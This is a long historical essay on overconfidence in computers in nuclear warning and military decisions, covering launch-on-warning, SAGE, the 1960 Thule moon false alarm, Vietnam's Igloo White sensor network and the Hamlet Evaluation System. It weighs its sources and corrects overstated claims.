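# Overconfidence in Computers in Military and Nuclear Decisions, from SAGE to Present-Day AI

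## How computers came into nuclear warning, and how to tell overconfidence from hindsight

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order, or withhold, the use of its own weapons. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, when the United States began to build SAGE, a computerised network for defence against Soviet bombers. They later spread to the radars and satellites that detect missiles and to the links that carry orders to the forces. They also spread outside the nuclear field, to the ships, missile batteries and headquarters where crews choose targets.

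Over the same seventy years, officials, officers and scientists repeatedly credited these machines with more judgement or reliability than they had, or expected them to improve faster than they did. A few proposed launching nuclear missiles on a warning computer's report, with very little human decision in between. Some made mistakes that a careful colleague could have pointed out at the time, while others look foolish only to readers who know how things turned out. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how nuclear warning works and why hardly anyone proposes to run it without computers.

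### Thirty minutes

A missile's flight time determines how quickly nuclear warning and decisions must happen. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) estimated that an intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. Satellites detect the heat of the burning engine within seconds of launch, but a computer has to process the raw readings before anyone can use them, which takes minutes. The American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile within 15 minutes, about halfway through its flight. A president who waits for radar confirmation therefore has about 15 minutes left to decide and get an order to the missile crews.

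Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast leave much less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say a warning system had detected a submarine missile off Oregon. It was a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1980s with American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which by Borning's figures would have arrived in 12 minutes or less. Warning times have not lengthened since. In *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, Peter L. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental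 attacks and "only minutes" for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

Missiles arrive much sooner than bombers, which take hours, and the sensors that watch for missiles produce far more data than a room of clerks could work through before impact. Borning was not enthusiastic about computers, but he thought it "quite impossible at present" to do without them in nuclear forces. He also recognized that more data and tighter deadlines leave people less time to check a computer's output, and that a computer typically gives no sign when events have gone beyond what its designers prepared it for.

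### From the sensor to the president

The fullest public account of how a warning begins comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Its director, Peter Hayes, went through the instruction point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026). Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

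The instruction splits the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing a launch from the aurora, solar glare, radio interference and known satellites overhead. Discrimination means working out from the missile's direction and position whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States. Notification means alerting the command centres by data link or voice.

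According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance between catching every launch and raising false reports, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders have chosen speed and accept more false reports as a result. For an attack on North America, the instruction repeatedly requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks a system designed on the assumption that warning will be unambiguous may rest on a delusion, since real information usually arrives in poor condition.

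Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how duty officers responded when a missile launch appeared during the Cold War at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command with its warning centre under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's command director called the sensor sites directly while the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opened a conference call with NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The director then told the others whether the missile threatened North America.

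That first call was a Missile Display Conference, which was routine because other countries often test missiles and launch satellites. If the officers could not rule out a threat, they convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in the senior duty officers of the three command posts and could send bomber crews to their aircraft. The next level was the Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the president and all the other senior officials. Borning noted in 1987 that nobody had ever called one. Threat Assessment Conferences were also rare. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 naval thesis that show six of them and a much larger number of routine calls. The names have since changed, and the 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

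A real launch on 14 March 1980 shows the middle of this ladder in use. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, American sensors detected two Soviet missiles from the Kurile Islands, which was not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon centre opened a Threat Assessment Conference at 21:32, and the president's emergency command aircraft began to roll. Five minutes later the tracks showed that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet soil, and the officers ended the conference. The sensors had worked correctly, but the early data fitted both a test and an attack, and people waited for better data.

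If the tracks had pointed the other way, the officers would have brought in the president. In Hays's account, a military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him, then chooses among prepared options. The Pentagon centre turns his choice into a short encrypted order, and crews check the order under rules that require two people to act. During the Cold War the United States also kept two jobs separate, with NORAD judging an attack and Strategic Air Command answering it, so that a warning could not lead directly to a launch.

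### Launch on warning and dual phenomenology

Launch on warning means firing retaliatory missiles because sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The opposite policy is to ride out the attack, confirm that it was real, and retaliate with whatever is left. As Borning explains, the pressure to fire early grew as missiles became more accurate. Silos are fixed targets, and if a state launches at once, the enemy's warheads hit empty silos. Missiles on submarines at sea do not face this threat.

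Hays describes a third policy between these two, launch under attack, which he defines as waiting for the first detonations before launching. Borning found other authors using the same phrase to mean launch on warning, so old documents need careful reading. The United States is deliberately vague about its choice, and Hays writes that its plans contain elements of all three policies.

A government that launches on warning has only its sensors and the software behind them as evidence that an attack is real. If it rides out the attack before responding, it can also see the damage.

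The main technical safeguard is dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor, in practice infrared satellites and radar, must confirm an attack. Solar glare can set off an infrared detector, but it gives no radar echo. Radar can also produce false alarms. The one that disrupted Odom's sleep in October 1979 came from a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon that had misread a space object as a missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. An object coming in from space has no burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect.

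An example with invented numbers shows how much the rule helps. Suppose a surprise attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year, and a satellite system would certainly detect it but also raises one false alert a year. An alert from the satellite system alone then has about one chance in a thousand of being real. Now add a radar that would also certainly detect a real attack, and that confirms only one in ten thousand false satellite alerts. False alerts that pass both sensors now come once in ten thousand years and real attacks once in a thousand, so a confirmed alert is real ten times out of eleven. Neither sensor has improved, so the gain comes entirely from the assumption that they fail independently.

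That assumption is the weak point, because both streams of data pass through computers and communication links to reach the command posts, and a fault there can produce a false warning whatever the sensors have detected. A training tape caused a false alert this way in 1979, and a failed chip caused false alerts in 1980. Borning pointed to the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, where a fire in a single cable tray in 1975 disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. He took it as a reason to distrust very small failure probabilities calculated by assuming that failures are independent.

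Coverage can also be incomplete. The instruction that Hayes analysed rates infrared and radar separately, and gives either one a "green" rating once it covers 75 percent of the threatened area. A quarter of that area may therefore lack the second sensor while the board shows green.

Following the rule also takes time. Radar detects an intercontinental missile only halfway through its flight, so a state that wants both confirmation and launch on warning must hold its conferences, reach its president and fire its missiles in the remaining fifteen minutes. If the attack comes from a submarine close to shore, the state may have to give up either confirmation or launch on warning.

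### Three kinds of overconfidence

People can trust a computer too much in quite different ways, and the evidence that would convict them differs as well.

People may expect a capability that does not arrive. For example, someone predicts that a machine will plan a battle or fly an aircraft within ten years, and it does not. Such a prediction is easy to judge if it included a date and a clear description of the task. Many included neither, and a promise of "soon" is hard to prove wrong. The mistake usually wastes money, but it can do much more harm if planners have already built a strategy around the promised machine.

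When a computer works under the conditions in which it was tested, its users may go on trusting it under other conditions. This is a particular risk in nuclear warning, because nobody can rehearse the conditions that matter most. Borning argued that confidence in a complex system requires testing in actual use, and that for nuclear command this would mean many periods of high alert, which would be far too dangerous. Simulations help only partly, because designers test for the events they have thought of and may miss others.

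The problem starts with the specification, which states what a program should do in every situation that may arise. A mathematician can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, but if the specification left something out, the proof does not show that the program will handle it correctly.

Or they may give the machine more authority to decide than its record justifies, which can happen even with a very good machine. The invented satellite system, with its one false alert a year, would be excellent for waking duty officers, but if it fired missiles itself, it would start a nuclear war within about a year. The hardware and the error rate are the same in both jobs, but an error in the second does far more harm and can't be taken back. So knowing that a system is "99 percent reliable" is of very little use without knowing what the system is allowed to do.

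### Four questions against hindsight

Anyone who reads old predictions about computers already knows which ones failed, which makes the failures look obvious. Asking the same four questions about every case gives some protection against this hindsight: who claimed what, what evidence was available at the time, what happened, and, if the machine was wrong, who or what caught the error.

The main way to tell overconfidence from hindsight is to look at the evidence available at the time. A claim was overconfident if that evidence already weighed against it, whatever happened afterwards. A planner can therefore be overconfident and get lucky, or make a sensible decision that turns out badly.

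Whether someone was overconfident also depends on what evidence they had. In 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter in a secret memo that the automated parts of the warning system might produce misleading signs of attack "from time to time"; Time reported on the memo after it was declassified. An official with access to the memo could not later claim that nobody had known, though a scientist outside government perhaps could. Brown also assured Carter that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. That is a strong claim about people and procedures, and it should be tested with the same four questions as a claim about a machine.

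Who catches an error depends partly on how people treat the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Neither is a fixed trait of a person or profession, and the same officer might show both in one career. Borning expected officers to be slower to dismiss a warning as a computer error when tension is high, which is when a false warning would do the most harm.

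*Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a note to Brzezinski dated 21 June, describes a minor false alarm that afternoon. A computer indication of attack from PARCS, a warning radar in North Dakota, led to a Threat Assessment Conference, held by telephone from 4:42 to 4:49. Evidence against an attack was available at once, because PARCS came late in the warning sequence and other sensors should have detected a real attack first. Odom wrote that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. NORAD caught the error, a computer mistake in the PARCS system. The computer was wrong, but it is hard to find anyone who was overconfident in it, because its report could only trigger a conference.

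## SAGE and the radar alarm set off by the moon, 1958 to 1960

In 1950 the United States was building a chain of 75 radar stations to watch for Soviet bombers, but some critics expected the new air defences to stop only 5 to 30 percent of an attack. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the year before, so the bombers that got through could destroy cities. The Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for help, and in 1951 MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to work on the problem. According to Richard McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, a declassified history written for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, the scientists wanted to automate air defence with digital computers when industry had barely begun to automate anything. Their system became SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, and its first sector, around New York, went into service in June 1958.

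### How SAGE worked

Speed was the main argument for using a computer. *SAGE Talk Transcript*, a talk from the period, warned that in a mass raid, fast bombers could arrive before the defenders had worked out their tracks.

In SAGE, equipment at each radar site converted the echoes into digital data and sent them by telephone line to a direction centre, a huge concrete blockhouse containing a pair of IBM computers. The computer combined the reports from many radars into tracks showing each aircraft's position and heading, and displayed them on screens. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, an operator could ask for information about an object on the screen and use a light gun to give it an identification number. Once the operators had picked a target and a weapon, the computer calculated an intercept course and sent steering instructions to a fighter or a Bomarc missile.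 Each combat centre, one level up, coordinated several direction centres.

SAGE was called "semi-automatic" because people still decided what to attack, but its planners hoped to rely on them less. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a description of SAGE's goal as supplementing "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man".

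### Did it cost more than the atomic bomb?

Thomas Finletter, the Air Force secretary, called Lincoln Laboratory the "Manhattan Project of air defense" before anyone had built a SAGE centre. Later writers compared the projects' costs. SAGE's cost "exceeded that of the Manhattan Project", according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, and Sankaran puts it at about three times as much.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by 1945, or very roughly $3.4 billion in 1964 prices. In November 1958 the Air Force forecast that SAGE would cost $2.195 billion through fiscal 1964, according to a second history by McMullen, *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965*. That is about two-thirds of the cost of the bomb after inflation. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) gives $8 billion in 1964 dollars, a little over twice the cost of the bomb. The larger figure may include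 radars and weapons that the Air Force counted separately. Neither figure supports the claim that SAGE cost three times as much as the bomb.

Congress learned in 1956 that SAGE's telephone lines might cost $200 million a year, and an appropriations committee ordered its staff to investigate. A bulk rate from the telephone company later lowered the estimate to $148 million.

The number of centres also varies between accounts. The first plan, in December 1953, called for 46 direction centres. By 1955 the Air Force had cut this to 32, with eight combat centres above them. For the finished network, the Computer Museum History Center counts 22 command centres, MITRE counts 24 direction centres and three combat centres, and the Computer History Museum counts 23 sites across the United States and Canada. The Computer Museum History Center also says each command centre had over 49,000 vacuum tubes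 and weighed 250 tons. Some of the difference in the counts probably comes from how each source treats the Canadian site and the buildings that housed both a direction centre and a combat centre.

### What SAGE promised and what it could do

The scientists who first proposed automation were fairly careful. In their August 1951 report, they warned the Air Force not to expect any spectacular solution, though they also predicted that an automated system would cover one air division by the end of 1956, about eighteen months before one did. A larger group that met at Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 1952 was bolder. Its members judged that existing and planned defences would destroy at most 20 percent of attacking bombers, and that a concentrated effort, with some expected breakthroughs, could raise this to 60 or 70 percent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, thought a defence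 that stopped 25 percent would be highly capable. He pointed out that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 percent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. These estimates were never tested, because Soviet bombers never attacked.

The formal trials on Cape Cod were small. MITRE dates them from October 1953 to June 1954, with test flights on two afternoons a week. At the end of 1953 Lincoln Laboratory was preparing to follow at most 64 aircraft tracks, using three radars. Problems appeared when it tried to build the full system. In June 1956 it admitted that the master computer program was nearly a year late, partly because the laboratory could not find enough programmers. The computers also had too little memory and could follow only 100 tracks at once, while the specification called for 400.

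Some Air Force officials wanted to prove that the first few centres worked before paying for the rest. Air Defense Command had already rejected a similar suggestion in 1955 as too slow. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the joint air-defence forces, wanted SAGE as soon as possible "with whatever capacity it may enjoy". He thought even a degraded SAGE would be far better than tracking bombers by hand. He may have been right, since McMullen credits SAGE with a major increase in the efficiency of radar surveillance. But ordering dozens of centres before the first one had worked was a gamble, as officials said at the time. When congressmen asked in 1957 whether SAGE was sluggish and inadequate, as press reports claimed, the Air Force's witnesses hardly defended it.

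The Army had a different complaint. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded its anti-aircraft units, warned in December 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to jamming of its radars and disruption of its communications. He argued that if SAGE chose every battery's targets, nobody could distribute fire properly once the links failed. Mickelsen had a stake in the argument, since he was also fighting to keep the Air Force from controlling his missiles. But in 1961, after tests that summer, the Air Force found that its new missile-warning radars needed some $40 million of protection against jamming, which suggests that the danger to radars was real.

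Missiles were a much bigger problem. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and a rocket that could reach orbit could also reach the United States. SAGE could not detect missiles, and a few of them could destroy its blockhouses. Many of the centres stood near bomber bases, so missiles aimed at the bombers would probably have hit them too, according to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a document on SAGE's back-up system. The Air Force planned ten hardened control centres but cancelled them all in March 1960. The basic network was complete in December 1961, according to the account published by the National Security Archive. At the time, planners were working out how to fight on after its destruction. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Congress that without a defence against missiles, defence against bombers "would contribute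 very little".

General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, had already raised the missile problem in October 1952. He recommended using the automated system against ballistic missiles and a simpler system, based on a British design, against bombers. In May 1953 the Air Force dropped the simpler system "for reasons which will not be enumerated here", as Partridge wrote to Chidlaw. The Air Force was clearly overconfident about SAGE's schedule and capacity, but its decision to defend against bombers first is much easier to justify, because the bombers already existed in 1953 and the missiles did not.

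SAGE's technology was also used outside air defence for many years. The engineer Jay Forrester invented magnetic-core memory to make MIT's Whirlwind computer more reliable, and the team wired in the first bank in August 1953. Because SAGE needed programmers, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, set up a division for the work. Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* credits the project with one of the first wide-area computer networks and with large advances in how people work with computers. SAGE also influenced J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist whose ideas helped lead to the internet. IBM, which built the computers, calls SAGE perhaps the most ambitious computing project in history and compares the system's work to modern air traffic control.

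### The moon over Thule

The Air Force had asked for missile-warning radars in June 1955 but shelved the idea when the estimated cost reached $1.3 billion. A month after Sputnik, it asked again. The new network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), would have sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. According to *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, by the Air Force historian Thomas Ray, the Air Force wanted BMEWS to approach 100 percent reliability and to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

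Thule had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They sent out two flat fans of radar energy, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A missile climbing from Soviet territory would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and the computer would use the missile's position and speed to estimate its path and landing point. The original design included tracking radars, which could follow a single object and were partly meant to reduce false alarms. To save money, the Air Force opened Thule without one, and construction of its first tracker began only in October 1960.

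The site reached initial operating capability on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose into the lower fan, and the display at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. About twenty minutes later the radar detected something in the upper fan. The computer produced no impact predictions, and the NORAD staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers then changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer.

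The moon, nearly a quarter of a million miles away, was far beyond the Thule radar's range of about 2,500 nautical miles, but its echoes could still be mistaken for missiles. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the edge of Thule's range returned in about three hundredths of a second, but one from the moon took about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. If the computer matched the moon's echo to the latest pulse, the moon would have seemed close. This would explain why, in Today I Found Out's popular retelling, *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the computer put the objects only 3,500 kilometres away.

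### What the officers saw

Accounts of the display differ. Borning wrote that the system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent, and Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the same figure. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports "dozens" of missiles. Commonplace Facts (2025) puts the number at nearly a thousand and says the alarm came minutes after the site opened. Ray, who drew on the contractor's final report and the command's histories, mentions only level five, with no percentage or number of missiles, and dates the site's opening to 1 October.

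Somebody may have translated "level five" into the 99.9 percent figure. If the computer did produce it, the figure could only have measured how well the echoes fitted an attack compared with the other explanations the computer's designers had allowed for, which did not include the moon.

Accounts also differ on why the officers doubted the alarm. According to Today I Found Out, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, noticed four oddities: the short range, the missing impact point, the lack of confirmation from Clear or Fylingdales, and a number of missiles far above the four that American intelligence thought the Soviets had. The lack of confirmation cannot have been a reason, because Clear did not begin operating until September 1961 and Fylingdales until September 1963. The number of missiles is a plausible reason, and a Soviet officer reasoned similarly in 1983 when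 his satellites showed only five. But it requires that the display showed a large number, which Ray does not confirm. The missing impact point is the safest reason to accept, because it is the only one that appears in both accounts.

According to the same retelling, level five gave Slemon authority to order a retaliatory strike. This is doubtful, since NORAD assessed attacks and Strategic Air Command was responsible for retaliating. With no second BMEWS site to consult, the staff caught the error by noticing what was missing from the computer's output.

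### What the specification left out

Borning used the moon to show why proving that a program matches its specification cannot make a warning system safe. If the specification requires an alarm whenever the computer receives strong echoes that do not look like meteors, a program can be proved correct and still raise the alarm when the moon rises. Borning thought "proof of relative consistency" would be a better name for such a proof, because it compares two written descriptions without checking either against the real world.

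The planners had named meteors and atmospheric phenomena as possible sources of false alarms, but their list was incomplete. After the moon set off the alarm at Thule, test equipment used during maintenance and vehicles driving near the antennas also caused false alarms there. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at both Thule and Clear until engineers installed a fix in July 1961.

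A broader rule, such as "report missiles and nothing else", would still require the original list. The rule covers the moon, but nobody can program it without first specifying how a missile's echo differs from every other echo.

Thule is an imperfect example for Borning's argument, because a tracking radar would probably have shown that the object was moving far too slowly to be a missile. Some of the blame therefore belongs to a budget cut that officials knew about.

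Borning also accepted that routine operation quickly exposes mistakes like this one, but he worried more about crises that nobody can rehearse. David Parnas, a software engineer, made a similar argument against missile-defence software in the 1980s. Borning's example was the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

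## Sensors, statistics and the computer in Vietnam, 1966 to 1972

SAGE used radar to detect bombers in an open sky. In Vietnam, the United States used sensors and computers to look for trucks under jungle, and other computers to keep monthly scores of how firmly the South Vietnamese government controlled some 12,000 hamlets. The machines mostly worked, but officials had much more trouble telling whether the information going into them was true.

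### The plan for an electronic barrier

American aircraft had bombed North Vietnam since February 1965, but soldiers and supplies still reached the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the mountains of southern Laos. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested slowing this traffic with a line of barbed wire and mines. That summer Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, asked a group of scientists to assess the idea through the Jason Division, which arranged short defense studies by outside academics. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, the scientists concluded that the bombing was having no real effect on the fighting in the South. They recommended a barrier of sensors and small mines, which aircraft would drop along the trail.

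They estimated the cost at about $800 million, not counting the aircraft. McNamara had reason to think this was cheap compared with bombing the North. He estimated that every extra thousand sorties (flights by a single aircraft) against the North would cost $20 million and four aircraft with their crews, and the United States was already flying 12,000 sorties a month. At that rate, $800 million would pay for little more than three months of bombing.

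The scientists warned that results would come slowly, because supplies already on the trail would keep the war going for a while. They also expected the North Vietnamese to respond by tricking the sensors, sweeping up the mines, bringing in anti-aircraft guns or finding new routes. Their reports contained many of the reasons the barrier might fail, so it is hard to call them overconfident. McNamara had decided to test the idea before the reports reached him, and he started the project without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to comment on them. Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had already dismissed a barrier as a wasted effort that would take too many troops and too long to build.

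Sharp was wrong about how long the electronic part would take. The scientists thought it could perhaps be ready "by a year or so from go-ahead", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McNamara put an Army general in charge in September 1966, and the sensor network began operating in December 1967, closer to schedule than SAGE had been. Sharp was closer to right about the other part, a line of strongpoints, minefields and barbed wire just south of the border between the two Vietnams. North Vietnamese artillery disrupted construction so badly that it stopped early in 1968.

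### From a passing truck to an air strike

The sensor network became known as Igloo White. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* divides it into three parts: the sensors, the aircraft that relayed their signals, and a surveillance centre in Thailand.

Aircraft dropped two kinds of sensor. Acoustic sensors, adapted from a device for hunting submarines, hung from the trees by their parachutes and picked up sounds. Seismic sensors fell through the branches, stuck nose-first in the soil and picked up vibrations from passing vehicles. Aircraft also scattered "gravel" mines the size of an aspirin. These were too weak to injure anyone, but when a tyre or boot set one off, it made a noise that the acoustic sensors could pick up.

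The sensors transmitted continuously or at fixed intervals to an aircraft circling overhead. The aircraft relayed the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom air base, where a computer stored them. Analysts called up the data and compared them with a chart of the sensors' locations. When they found a target that seemed worth attacking, they alerted a flying command post, and a controller on board called in an air strike.

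A row of sensors along a road could also reveal a convoy's speed. Suppose two sensors lay a kilometre apart and the second picked up the trucks four minutes after the first. The convoy was moving at 15 kilometres an hour, so in 20 minutes it should be five kilometres farther on, and the aircraft could aim there. The calculation is simple and exact, but it assumes the trucks neither stop nor turn off the road.

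In Igloo White, an analyst chose the target and a controller sent the aircraft, so the computer had less authority than the phrase "automated battlefield" suggests. But neither person could see the jungle, and both depended on the sensors for most of what they knew about it.

### What the sensors found

The Air Force planned two trials, one against trucks and one against soldiers on foot. The first began in December 1967 in an area of Laos where truck traffic funnelled through a few valleys. By the end of the month the analysts could locate convoys precisely enough for aircraft to attack them successfully.

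The trial of the sensors against soldiers had barely begun when North Vietnamese troops surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, and commanders diverted the sensors to its defence. The sensors revealed patterns of enemy movement and supplied targets for artillery and aircraft, and the base held out. Khe Sanh is the best evidence in the system's favour, but the North Vietnamese had massed their troops there, which made them much easier to find than small groups walking through Laos. Because of the diversion, nobody had finished testing whether the sensors could find such groups on the trail.

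From the autumn of 1968 to the spring of 1972, the Air Force used the network in seven campaigns called Commando Hunt. By the end, the trail had about 4,000 miles of roads, rivers and paths, many of them parallel so that traffic could bypass a blocked section. At least 30,000 people operated, repaired and defended it.

The Air Force measured its success largely by counting the trucks it destroyed or damaged. By 1971 its claims for a single year exceeded American estimates of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The claims could still have been true, since the Soviet Union and China could send replacements, and a damaged truck could be repaired and hit again. But losses on that scale should have made it hard to supply an army, and North Vietnam was able to invade the South in March 1972.

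Such a count could easily grow too large. Sensors detected noise or vibration, so silence after an air strike could mean that the trucks had burned, that the drivers had switched off their engines, or that the bombs had destroyed the sensor. A decoy that made the right noise could draw an attack and be counted as a kill. If the counting rules required only one hit to claim a truck, a truck that was repaired and returned to service could be claimed again.

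Nalty concludes that Commando Hunt did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He blames the jungle, the resilience of the North Vietnamese, their control over the pace of the war, the limits of the technology and a lack of good information about the trail. A defender of the campaigns could answer that they were meant to prevent a major offensive while American troops withdrew, and that none came until 1972. The sensors may deserve some of the credit, but the North Vietnamese could choose when to attack, so the delay does not show that the bombing had stopped them.

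### Westmoreland's automated battlefield

General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and then became the Army's chief of staff, expected the sensors to lead to an automated battlefield within ten years. In a 1969 speech, excerpted in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" using data links, computers that helped to evaluate intelligence, and automated fire control. He was confident that the Army's early solutions for finding the enemy in Vietnam were steps toward such a battlefield.

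Westmoreland had some evidence for this. The truck trial had gone well, and the sensors had helped to defend Khe Sanh. But he was extrapolating from cases where the enemy had been easiest to find. Locating a truck also didn't show what it was carrying, and some of the cargo on the Ho Chi Minh Trail was food for the people who ran the trail. Present-day targeting software does some of what he described, but it arrived decades later than he predicted.

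### Letter grades for hamlets

American officials in Saigon started the other system, the Hamlet Evaluation System, in January 1967 at McNamara's request. It had a harder purpose than finding trucks, which was to track the progress of "pacification," the effort to bring the South Vietnamese countryside under the government's control.

Each month the American adviser in every district filled in a worksheet for each of his hamlets. It covered 35 topics, including Viet Cong attacks, local defence, schools, medical care and drinking water. Staff in the provincial capital reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them. Hamlet grades ran from A, for completely pacified, to E, with a separate category, VC, for hamlets under Viet Cong control.

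In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company in Massachusetts, to find out whether the ratings could be trusted. To compare them with other evidence, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, converted each letter into a number, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaged the numbers. An average can hide a rating that would matter to a family deciding whether it was safe to stay in a hamlet. An E for Viet Cong attacks and As for schools and medical care would average 3.67, close to a B.

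The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) produced about 90,000 pages of data and reports a month, according to a RAND report quoted in Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017). Those pages held less independent information than their number suggests. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation the questions shared. Conditions in a hamlet may really have risen and fallen together. Advisers may also have formed a general impression of a hamlet and answered the detailed questions to match.

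### Checking the advisers' answers

Pool and colleagues began their fieldwork in August 1967 and interviewed advisers in 40 districts. Of the 40 advisers, 22 could not speak Vietnamese. Three-quarters relied for information on the district chief, a South Vietnamese official, even though the worksheet also asked how well his government was managing the hamlet. Danger affected the ratings too, because seven of the 11 advisers who thought security in their district was low visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets. The system therefore had the least first-hand information about the places where control was most in doubt.

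Vietnamese students then interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades using correlation coefficients, which are 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when there is no such relationship.

| Ratings compared with the advisers' | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hamlet residents, overall | 0.07 |
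| Hamlet chiefs, overall | 0.35 |
| Hamlet chiefs, security only | 0.53 |
| Researchers, security only | 0.53 |
| Researchers, development only | 0.14 |

The residents' grades came within one letter of the advisers' in 68.9 percent of hamlets, only 2.1 percentage points above the 66.8 percent that the researchers calculated chance alone would produce.

Pool and colleagues nevertheless judged the system "basically sound" for following the whole country and its districts, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They had some good arguments. Their own interviews were unreliable too, which would lower their agreement with the advisers' ratings even if the advisers were right. Nearly all the hamlets sampled were graded B, C or D, and such a narrow range also tends to lower a correlation. Advisers were more optimistic overall than the other sources, but a constant bias would not affect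 the trend. The researchers found no sign that ratings crept upward during an adviser's tour.

Other parts of their case are weaker. They counted grades within one letter of each other as agreeing, so an adviser's B matched an A, B or C from someone else. It was also too dangerous for the interviewers to enter any hamlet rated E or VC. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate inflation, but they recommended that the Army judge advisers on candour and accuracy rather than on progress, which suggests they thought advisers were tempted to inflate their grades.

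They called their work a study of reliability, meaning whether different observers gave similar ratings, and said they could not prove validity, meaning whether the ratings matched the actual state of pacification. Two observers who believe the same district chief can agree completely and both be wrong. Using a computer to average their grades to two decimal places doesn't make the result more accurate. The Soviet RYAN model, which estimated the risk of an American attack in the 1980s, also depended on poor inputs.

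The researchers also said that analysts could use the data to follow security across a district over time, but should not rely on a single indicator in a single hamlet. They said an adviser who changed a grade because he had learned more should mark it with an asterisk, so that nobody in Saigon would mistake his new opinion for a change in the hamlet.

### The Tet offensive

At the end of 1967 the system classified about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population as living in relatively secure areas. On a visit to the United States late that year, Westmoreland said the enemy was badly hurt and suggested the war might be won in two years. On 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese forces attacked cities across the country. They held the old citadel in Hue for about three weeks.

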